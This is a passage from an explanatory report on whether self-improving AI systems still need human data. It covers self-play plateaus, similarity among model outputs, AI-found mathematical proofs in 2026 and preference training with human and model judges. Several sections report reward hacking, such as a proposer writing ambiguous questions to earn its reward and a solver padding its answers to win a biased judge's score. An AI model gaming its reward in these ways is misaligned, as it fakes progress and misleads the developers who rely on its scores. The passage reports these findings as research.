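The gain splits into two parts. Suppose that the small model has learned the previous round's distribution, *p_{t−1}*, exactly. The average surprise of the old data is then its entropy, *H*(*p_{t−1}*), a measure of variety. The average surprise of the new data is its own entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. Subtracting gives

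$$C_t = \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}) + \big[H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})\big]$$

For example, suppose the last round contained four kinds of question in the proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the new round contains all four equally often. If each question counts as a single token, the average surprise rises from 1.75 to 2.25 bits. The shift accounts for a quarter of a bit of that increase, and the greater variety accounts for the other quarter.

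If the four kinds were equally common last time and the new round contains only two of them, the divergence is 1 bit but the entropy falls by 1 bit, so the gain is zero. A gain of zero can therefore mean that nothing has changed or that the range of questions has narrowed. A large gain isn't always a good sign, because the small model would also predict gibberish poorly.

In the plain loop, the gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4. Across the six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The drop is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show what goes wrong.

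### Rival explanations

One explanation for the plateau in long self-play runs is reward hacking, in which the proposer finds a way to score well without writing useful questions. Wang and colleagues cite other research that reaches this conclusion. Dineen and colleagues point out that reward hacking is difficult in Go, because a player can't stay hard to beat without playing well. It is easier for a proposer rewarded for splitting the solver's votes, since a question can do that just by being ambiguous.

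Another explanation is loss of variety. In experiments by Dineen and colleagues, most of the damage happened between the first and second rounds. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the solver's average success rate on the proposer's questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86, well above the 0.7 limit for useful practice. Standard measures of repeated wording didn't reveal the problem, because the proposer was rephrasing a small set of templates.

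The solver can lose variety too. In the plain loop that Wang and colleagues studied, the average number of different correct solutions the model found in eight attempts fell from 2.64 at the peak to 1.41 in round 15. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so it had lost some abilities altogether, as well as variety.

A weak verifier may also be responsible. A model trained on the majority vote of its own answers can't learn an answer it rarely gives, and the vote provides no further correction once those answers agree. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for the weak-verifier explanation on tasks with no single right answer, where a judge model scores the responses. With a fixed judge, the solver improved for about three rounds and then levelled off. When the judge also kept learning, the solver was still improving in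 round 10. In the same experiments, R-Zero and *G-Zero* (2026), a related method without a judge, peaked in round 2.

But better checking isn't enough by itself. According to the appendix, the plain loop that declined so steeply marked its answers against the true ones. The SQL experiments also stalled, even though a database doesn't make mistakes about what a query returns. (It can't tell whether the English question really asks for that result, so even this verifier covers only part of the task.)

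Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a model's fixed size also limits self-play, because the model has to grow, or think for longer, to absorb richer material. When they measured epiplexity during self-play on coding exercises, it fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of rising.

Each of these explanations probably accounts for part of the problem. For instance, a proposer that exploits its reward will settle on a few templates, and a judge that can't distinguish good answers from bad won't prevent this.

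### Does the missing information have to come from people?

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy declines. Wang and colleagues stopped once the information gain had stayed below a tenth of its initial value for two rounds. This raised the average final accuracy of the six methods from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below what picking the best round in hindsight would have given. Stopping early doesn't help the model improve past the plateau, though.

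Other remedies improve the self-play loop without new data. Dineen and colleagues blocked a random quarter of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch, which forced it to keep finding new ways to write questions. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 39.4 to 43.8. Blocking a quarter was too much for the 4-billion-parameter model and lowered its score, but blocking 15% helped slightly.

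J-Zero trains its judge on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. For example, the solver answers a task directly, then answers it again in smaller steps, and the judge learns to rate the second answer higher. When Chu and colleagues had another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare such pairs, it chose the step-by-step answer only 21% of the time in the first round, but 70% to 80% in later ones. The "zero data" label leaves out an earlier human contribution, however, because the first judge was a ready-made reward model based on preferences that people had helped to select.

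The remaining remedies add outside material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, which uses a small sample from a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. R-Few shows the proposer up to five of these examples at a time and also includes them in the solver's training. SPICE, an earlier method, has the proposer write questions about documents instead. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

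| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the collection | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the collection | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE, documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| Whole collection, no self-play | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model did as well with about 11,600 examples plus self-play as with all 232,000 examples and no self-play. The smaller model still learned considerably more from the full set.

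A few human examples also help a proposer find new topics. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models invent 1,000 requests and estimated how many distinct kinds there were. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 wrote the most varied set, with the equivalent of 12 kinds. The best method that drew on a standard pool of 175 example instructions produced the equivalent of 29 kinds, more than the 20 in the pool itself.

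Wang and colleagues found that questions alone can be enough to improve a model. When the model stopped gaining information from its training, they gave it outside mathematics questions that resembled those it was getting wrong and differed from what it had just practised. The model worked out and checked its own answers. This training raised its mathematics average from 53.6 to 55.7.

Most of the outside material in these experiments came from people, directly or through models that had rewritten it, but all of it was recorded data that developers can reuse. The explanation for the plateaus does not require a human source. As with model collapse, instruments or automatic checkers could supply the missing information. Successors to R-Zero have moved in this direction. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model that searches for information without a prepared set of questions, and *Agent0* gives the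 model tools while it solves problems.

Liu and colleagues say that a system practising on a fixed collection of material will eventually exhaust it, so they want the proposer to look for new sources that match the solver's current weaknesses. This is an argument for a continuing supply of outside information. Living people could provide some of it, but they would compete with experiments, simulations and every other source.

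### The case for leaving human data behind

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, make the strongest case against relying on human data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a system can become competent at many things by imitating people but can't get far beyond them that way. In their view, models have already learned much of what they can from human data in mathematics, coding and science, and that data can't contain discoveries no one has made yet. They conclude that systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years.

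Human judgement, like human examples, can limit what a system learns. If an expert rates plans before anyone tries them, the system learns to produce plans the expert likes and never discovers better ones the expert would have dismissed. Silver and Sutton instead want rewards based on measured results, such as a patient's heart rate, a student's exam results or the carbon dioxide in the air. They also warn that a system trained to reason like people inherits people's errors. A model trained on the thought of a few centuries ago would have explained physics in Newton's terms and needed experiments to get further.

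A recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language. It began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more through its own attempts, using a proof checker to verify them. Mathematics resembles Go in that a program can check the results, and AI systems have since found proofs for open problems in mathematics.

Silver later left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build systems that learn this way. It reportedly raised about $1.1 billion in early 2026. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the approach works outside games and mathematics.

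### Tasks without an exact verifier

The best reply is that most real tasks have nothing like a Go score or a proof checker. Nobody can compute whether an essay is moving, a business plan is wise, or a scientific hypothesis is worth a decade of work. Yu, Mou and colleagues surveyed the research on self-play for language models and found it concentrated in fields with checkable answers. The published gains are therefore little evidence of how well self-play works in other fields.

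The difficulty remains when a model is the judge. The same researchers gave nine models 150 comparisons in which greater length, neater formatting or a more confident tone could make the worse answer look better. Each model's average accuracy was between 36% and 54%, while guessing would give about 50%. Giving the models a list of criteria to apply raised this to between 64% and 84%. A solver trained against such a judge could earn higher scores by becoming wordier.

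J-Zero is the best evidence that self-play can work on open-ended tasks. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on three tests of writing and general helpfulness from 9.6 to 20.8, compared with 16.4 when the judge stayed fixed. Models also grade these tests, so the result doesn't show that people would have preferred the answers.

Silver and Sutton answer that real-world results can be used to judge an attempt even when no formula can. A business plan makes or loses money, and a treatment works or fails. This is true, but such results are slow and expensive to get and hard to repeat. AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of finished games. If each attempt took a year to assess, a system would have to run millions at once to get the same amount of practice, and many would affect real patients or customers. Better simulations would help only where someone already understands the subject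 well enough to build them. A system that learned more from each attempt would need fewer attempts, but the language models in these experiments show little sign of this yet.

For some tasks, the result is a human reaction. Silver and Sutton's examples of useful feedback include a person reporting whether a cake tasted good, how tired they feel after exercise or how bad their headache is. These reports are new human data, although the person is no longer showing the system how to do the task.

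## Whether human thinking finds ideas that models miss

People can judge a model's attempts, for example by saying that a cake made from its recipe tasted bad. They can also suggest a recipe that the model would never have tried. A model learns nothing from attempts it doesn't make, so people may be worth consulting if they think of ideas that models miss, even if most of their suggestions are worse than the model's own.

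### Average quality, best idea and variety

Suppose a model and a group of people each propose five uses for an abandoned railway tunnel, and a judge scores each proposal out of ten. The model proposes five versions of a mushroom farm, which all score 7. The people propose five different uses, which score 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The model's average is higher, at 7 compared with 5, but the people have the best idea and a wider range of ideas.

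A council that has to choose a proposal without reading it should take one of the model's. If it can study all ten first, it will end up choosing one of the people's ideas, and the weak ones only add some reading. The variety in people's proposals also protects against mistakes in the scores. If the tunnel turns out to be too dry for mushrooms, all five of the model's proposals fail.

### When a weaker source improves a stronger group

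Suppose five models each solve the same 80 of 100 problems whose answers a verifier can check, because they learned similar things from similar text. A sixth model of the same kind adds nothing. A person solves only 30, but which problems the person solves is unrelated to which ones the models solve. On average, the person will solve 30% of the 20 problems the models missed, or 6, which brings the total to 86.

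The benefit disappears if the person's 30 problems are all easy ones that the models also solve. It also shrinks as the models improve. Once they solve 99 of the 100 problems, the same person adds an average of 0.3 problems, and a different kind of model might add as much for less money.

Without a verifier, someone has to combine the answers before knowing which are right, and a weak source can then do harm. Suppose the models estimate a quantity and all make the same error, with a standard deviation σ*m* of 10, so averaging more models doesn't help. A person's error has a standard deviation σ*h* of 20. If the person's estimate gets a weight *w* in the average and the models' shared estimate gets the rest, the variance of the combined error is

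$$(1-w)^2\sigma_m^2 + w^2\sigma_h^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_h$$

where ρ is the correlation between the person's error and the models' error.

| Weight on the person | Error variance, independent errors (ρ = 0) | Error variance, related errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 85 | 103 |
| 20% | 80 | 112 |
| 40% | 100 | 148 |
| 50% | 125 | 175 |

Suppose a person's error variance is four times that of a group of models. If their errors are independent, including the person's answer at the best weight, 20%, reduces the group's error variance by a fifth. At weights above 40%, leaving the person out would be better. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, giving the person any positive weight increases the error. The person can help only if the correlation, ρ, is less than σ*m*/σ*h*, the ratio of the models' typical error to the person's. If the models halved their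 typical error and the person's stayed the same, that limit would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, so people's errors would have to be even less correlated with the models' for people to remain useful.

### How alike model answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that models make the same mistakes. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, and had each model answer every request 50 times with settings that encourage variation. A program then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. The comparison gives a score near 0 for texts on unrelated subjects and 1 for identical texts.

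When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a phone case. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

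Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the scores exaggerate how similar the answers are. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction, though much less than a comparison with unrelated texts suggests.

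They also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. Less common choices included a candle, a glacier and a calligrapher. To summarize such a spread in one number, they used the effective number of comparisons,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

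where *p_i* is the share of comparison *i*. Three equally common comparisons give 3. The 750 answers gave 6.2, but 132 of them offered a menu of several metaphors. Among the answers that committed to one metaphor, the effective number was only 1.9, and 85% chose the river.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore reject the two-cluster description, but they don't deny that one idea dominates. They also found that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, which made it an unusually favourable example.

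Neither study includes a comparable set of answers from people, which is the measurement that matters most for judging human usefulness. "Time is a river" is among the oldest metaphors, so people might repeat it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but didn't use it because they suspected that models had written most of the submissions. A developer who wanted to buy varied writing from people would face the same problem.

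### Comparisons with people

*Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) compared models with 100,000 people on a creativity test in which the task is to name ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible. A program scores each list by measuring the distances in meaning between the nouns. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the participants had a higher average than any model in the study. The test is narrow because it doesn't measure problem solving, and the models are now several generations old.

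Research proposals are closer to the kind of human idea that might be useful to an AI system. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in language processing to write one proposal each and had a language model write proposals on the same topics. Other researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the model's proposals as more novel (5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale) and slightly less feasible. But the model often repeated itself, and only about 200 of the 4,000 first drafts it generated on a topic were distinct.

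*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by the same team, tested whether the reviewers had been right. Each of 43 researchers received a human or a model proposal at random and spent more than 100 hours carrying it out. When reviewers scored the finished projects, ratings fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas now scored higher on several measures. Apparently some of the novelty that reviewers had admired disappeared when the ideas were put into practice. This is the clearest evidence of a human advantage in ideas, but it comes from one field and a 2024 model.

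Human ideas may also be losing the independence that makes them valuable. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with access to ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the assisted stories more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study of more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT, reports that 68% used it to develop research ideas. Consulting the models raises ρ in the table above, so an AI system that asked these scientists for new ideas could get back a polished version of its own.

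### Why models converge, and what restores variety

Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, and some learn from text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues mention both as possible causes but couldn't test them, because companies don't disclose their training data.

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) gives evidence for another cause, the people who choose between answers during preference training. When two answers were equally correct, people tended to prefer the one that a base model considered more probable. Suppose the reward for an answer *y* is its real quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, π₀(*y*). Developers usually also penalize the trained model for moving away from the base model, and β is the strength of that penalty. Among answers of equal quality, training then leads to

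$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

For example, suppose a base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. Users will now rarely see the third joke, even though nobody rated it as worse. So human judgement can narrow the range of a model's output, even though that range comes from human writing, and a base model may be able to produce many ideas that its post-trained version seldom produces.

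If the ideas are still in the model, a better way of getting answers from it might bring them out. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method that allows less likely words when the model is less confident. It reduced near-identical answers, but 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. This is weak evidence about other methods, since Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p didn't increase variety over ordinary sampling in human evaluations collected by its developers.

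Changing the request had a larger effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, or telling it to think of the metaphor most models would choose and avoid it. All five increased the spread of the embeddings, but it is less certain that they increased the variety of ideas. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers that the model couldn't classify roughly doubled. Some of those answers may have been original, but others may just have been obscure.

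*Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking a model for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability. This method raised variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

Using several models also helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how many independent directions the answers spread in, and found an average of 17 for one model and 44 for all 15 together. Part of the difference is due to the number of answers, since 50 answers from one model can't spread in more than 49 directions, and the pool contained 750. With the poet wording, which is a sentence of instructions, the figure for the same 15 models rose to 120. At least on this measure, then, low variety under a plain request is poor evidence of what models can produce.

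A model can also get new starting points from documents. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had one model write small interactive programs and then practise solving the tasks in them. To write the programs, the model drew on a memory of its earlier designs and on documents sampled from a large pretraining collection. For a model with 30 billion parameters, training this way scored 5.3 points higher on average across eight tests than training on the best fixed set of tasks. Liu and colleagues call the documents a critical component, because a model that works only from its own knowledge can't set challenges beyond it. However, the documents came from existing data, so the experiment didn't test whether new human writing would help.

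### What the mathematical discoveries of 2026 add

All these comparisons look at what models miss. Work in mathematics in 2026 showed that people miss ideas too, and that models can search areas that people overlook.

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that a slightly adapted square grid is close to the best way to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model found a better arrangement using tools from algebraic number theory. The tools had existed for decades, but mathematicians thought it far-fetched to apply them to plane geometry. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* relays the mathematician Thomas Bloom's explanation of why people had missed it. A person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, assume Erdős was wrong, think of extending the construction to number fields, and know the specialized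 theory needed to do so. Few people met all four conditions, but the model did, with what Bloom calls "superhuman levels of patience".

The model kept the scale fixed and moved to richer number systems at each step. The obvious approach, using larger and larger pieces of one extended number system, leads back to Erdős's limit. Will Sawin of Princeton writes that no human had seen why the model's approach should work. The model combined ideas from the human literature in a new way.

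The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials. It states that if a certain measure of local stretching is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in more than two dimensions. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that it fits into a single social media post. In 2017, someone had remarked on a mathematics forum that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could write down a counterexample.

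On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 of them, or 21%, as counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving or disproving general statements by argument. That is harder to explain as a long search for one odd object. Still, mathematicians quoted in Infobae's *El avance matemático de la IA empuja a la ciencia* (2026) saw no surprising ideas or new lines of research in the papers. In La Nación's *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos*, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford says he thinks AI widens the range of what can be proved but not the range of ideas to explore.

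The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September fits his description. The problem is whether the equations for the motion of a smooth fluid can break down, and OpenAI's model settled it in 88 hours. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University says the model followed an approach that other mathematicians had been developing for years. El Mostrador's *La IA podría reescribir las matemáticas como las conocemos* (2026) reports that Spain's Royal Mathematical Society named Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng among them. Martínez-Zoroa calls the 166-page proof a kind of Frankenstein made of different parts of research. He has a stake in who gets credit, but he is also one of the people best able to recognize the parts.

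Most of these verdicts came before OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 26 October. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991, and it says that waves can focus very strongly only briefly. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved it in two dimensions in 2019. In 2025 Wang and Joshua Zahl proved one of its consequences, the Kakeya conjecture, in three dimensions. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension, which implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension.

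杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a Chinese report on the announcement, says the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary partial differential equation. If so, the model invented a tool as well as using existing ones, which counts against the view that it only recombines existing ideas. It is harder to tell how much the equation owes to earlier work. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and the outside experts OpenAI consulted advised releasing this one for mathematicians to analyse freely.

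### An idea that passed from one AI system to another

The invariant subspace problem has a better-documented history. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space linearly, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, and at least two, every operator has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. The problem is whether this remains true for every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the standard extension of ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions.

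Mathematicians had worked on the invariant subspace problem for decades. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), traces the positive results from 1954, when Aronszajn and Smith settled the case of compact operators, to Victor Lomonosov's much wider theorem of 1973. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no invariant subspace, but on Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. For Hilbert spaces, two well-known attempts aimed to show the opposite, that every operator has an invariant subspace. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 but withdrew it when a gap appeared, and Enflo published a paper in 2023 that reached the same conclusion.

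Claude proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published the five-page construction of an operator whose only closed invariant subspaces are the two trivial ones. The operator is the limit of a sequence of simpler operators built on finite-dimensional spaces of growing size. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the accompanying computer proof, ran it through three separate checkers, and confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

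The new proof drew directly on another AI system's solution to an easier problem about *hyperinvariant* subspaces, which OpenAI had published that autumn. A hyperinvariant subspace is invariant under *T* and under every operator that commutes with *T*, meaning that applying the two operators in either order gives the same result. Claude read the construction on 5 November, and an internal version of the model had the new proof by 14 November.

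The two constructions differ in how they combine blocks into an operator. OpenAI's model separated the blocks of its operator with projections that commute with *T*. These projections help with the easier problem, because a hyperinvariant subspace would have to be compatible with all of them. But they rule out success on the harder one. If a projection *P* commutes with *T*, then *T*(*Px*) = *P*(*Tx*) for every point *x*, so *T* never moves a point out of the range of *P*, and that range is an invariant subspace. Claude instead joined copies of the same block by small perturbations.

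Mathematicians often take this kind of step when they read each other's papers, by finding the part of a method that blocks a stronger result and replacing it. People supplied the question, the definitions and the general strategy of building strange operators from simple pieces. AI systems took the last two steps, which suggests that one system can help another make progress, a role that only human minds can fill according to the argument for human exploration. Although the two systems came from different companies, they presumably learned from much of the same mathematics, and one still found something that the other had missed.

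Two researchers recognized the importance of an idea that an AI system had produced but apparently passed over. While reading a paper on the speed of matrix multiplication that OpenAI published on 24 November, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed that one intermediate step was a major result of its own. The step gives a lower limit on the size of a circuit that checks a list for duplicates, and this limit grows faster than the length of the list. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, researchers had sought a limit of this kind since the early 1970s, and OpenAI hadn't presented it as a discovery. The computer-checked part of the paper doesn't fully cover this step.

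Open problems are also a biased way to compare what people and models miss. The list excludes every problem that mathematicians have already solved, so anything a model solves there is something people had missed. Finding out how often the reverse happens would require tracking the list over time. OpenAI's model has not even partly solved about 3,600 of the company's 4,000 problems. If mathematicians solve some of these without AI before newer models do, that would be good evidence that people and models look for ideas in different places. People also chose all 4,000 questions, so the results don't show whether a model would have thought to ask them.

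### Whether new human ideas would improve a model

An idea that no model would have had may still be of little use as training data. To measure its value, researchers could train one copy of a model on human ideas and another on an equal number of model-made ideas, then count how many new problems each copy solves. The studies of sameness, creativity and research proposals examined the ideas but didn't train models on them. Ashok and May did train models on human and synthetic data, but only to check claims and answer questions about a text. Variety doesn't obviously explain the gain from their human examples, because the synthetic ones were about as varied.

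Once someone writes down an original idea, a system can use it without its author. To remain useful as a source of new ideas, living people would have to keep finding them before models do, often enough to be worth asking. Evidence on current models can't show how long that will last, because a new sampling method, a better model or a different system for the model to exchange ideas with could each reduce the number of ideas that only people find.

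A system may be able to use a new idea without training on it. Claude had its proof nine days after it read OpenAI's construction. The method would have been the same if a person had written that paper, and for Navier–Stokes, the model built on papers that people had written.

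## Human judgement where people set the standard

Whether an audience enjoyed a film depends only on the audience's reaction, so an AI system can't settle the question without consulting them. Mathematics is different because a proof is just as correct when a machine finds it, so a system that finds enough proofs can stop consulting mathematicians.

### Two reasons to ask a person

A dermatologist looks at a mole and thinks it is harmless. The patient reads the clinic's leaflet about moles and finds it confusing. The dermatologist's opinion is an estimate of a fact about cells, and a biopsy can prove it wrong. If a program's opinions matched the biopsies more often, the clinic would have no reason to prefer the dermatologist's. But whether the leaflet confuses the patient is a fact about how the patient responds to it. Even if the clinic checked by asking the patient what the leaflet recommends,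 the answer would be another of the patient's responses.

People are the best judges so far of whether a mole is harmless or a bridge will hold, but instruments or later results can prove more reliable. Only the person concerned can verify what they prefer, find clear or find funny. Many requests involve both kinds of question. A good answer about moles, for example, has to be accurate and also clear to whoever asked.

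Consent is the strictest case. A program might predict with near certainty that a patient would agree to an operation, but the surgeon still needs the patient's permission.

People's answers can still misrepresent what they like. They click the wrong button or get tired. Lambert notes that the visual layout of the options influences their choices and that labelling many examples in a row may shift their preferences. The remedy is to ask the same people again under better conditions, so they still set the standard.

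### From comparisons to a reward model

Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Nobody can write a formula for which poem is better, but most people can pick the one they prefer. Preference training turns such choices into a number that an algorithm can maximize.

Both answers usually come from the model in training or a closely related model, and the rater marks a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually keep only which answer the rater preferred, and that answer may still be bad if the other was worse.

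The next step is the reward model, typically a language model with an added output that gives a single score, *r*, for a request and an answer. The Bradley–Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score wouldn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, −log *P*(winner ≻ loser), averaged over all the comparisons. The loss is 0.31 if the model gave the winner a 73% chance and 1.31 if it gave the winner 27%, and training moves the scores further in the second case.

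In the last step, training adjusts the language model π to maximize the average score of its answers, minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The penalty grows as the model moves away from π₀, which here is the model before this step. The reward model only approximates what people want, and the penalty limits reward hacking, such as making answers longer to raise their scores.

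The method treats all raters as if they were one person. If 60% of them prefer a blunt answer and 40% a warm one, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The objective above then has the solution

$$\frac{\pi(\text{blunt})}{\pi(\text{warm})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{blunt})}{\pi_0(\text{warm})}\; e^{(r_{\text{blunt}}-r_{\text{warm}})/\beta}$$

If both answers were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the blunt answer becomes 58 times as likely as the warm one. The model then gives the warm answer, which 40% of people prefer, less than 2% of the time. With β at 1, it would give the warm answer 40% of the time, so this technical setting determines how closely the model's answers reflect the minority's preference.

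Some groups have no common ranking. If three raters rank three poems ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores for the poems are equal, so they don't show that every rater had a clear favourite.

It therefore matters a lot who does the rating. Ziems and colleagues point out that annotators' judgements become the "human preferences" used in training, including whatever in them reflects the annotators' own position in society. Annotators' taste for familiar wording can also narrow what a model writes.

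### Replacing raters with models and written principles

By Lambert's figures, one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model can make one for less than a cent. In 2022 Anthropic pioneered the use of model comparisons in place of human ones with a method called constitutional AI, which begins with a list of written principles. A model drafts an answer, criticizes it against a principle, revises it, and repeats this with other principles. Developers then fine-tune the model on the final versions. For the preference stage, a model reads two answers and a principle and chooses the answer that fits the principle better. The rest of the training proceeds as it does with human comparisons.

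People still write the principles, so they state their judgement once instead of making thousands of separate choices. The model then decides what each principle means in a particular case. Anthropic has also experimented with having outside groups write the principles.

A newer method gives every request its own marking scheme, or rubric. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Some rubric items, such as whether the answer lists exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture, are almost as easy to check as whether a program passes a test. Others, such as whether the language is engaging, still depend on somebody's taste. Usually one model writes the rubric and another applies it, which allows reinforcement learning on tasks that have no exact verifier.

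Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias. If each rater picks the more popular answer just 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 independent raters will find it about 98% of the time. Repeated votes from a model that favours long answers won't remove that bias. Some of the work Lambert reviews got the best results by sending the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to models. In the equal-budget experiments described earlier, cheap model-made comparisons also gave better results for some tasks, though models graded those results too.

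### How often model judges agree with people

In the best-known result, from 2023, strong model judges agreed with human preferences on general chat over 80% of the time, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that well-instructed judges agree with people on subjective questions at least as well as people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) cites a comparison across 20 datasets that found large differences between models and tasks.

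A judge can get the highest possible score on an average of this kind without ever agreeing with the minority. On questions where people split 80 to 20, a judge that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, and no judge that gives one answer per question could do better.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) tested whether LLM judges that agree with one another also agree with people. Three people and five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of scorers, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and spacing and 0 is none.

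| What they scored | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer did the task | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer made things up | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

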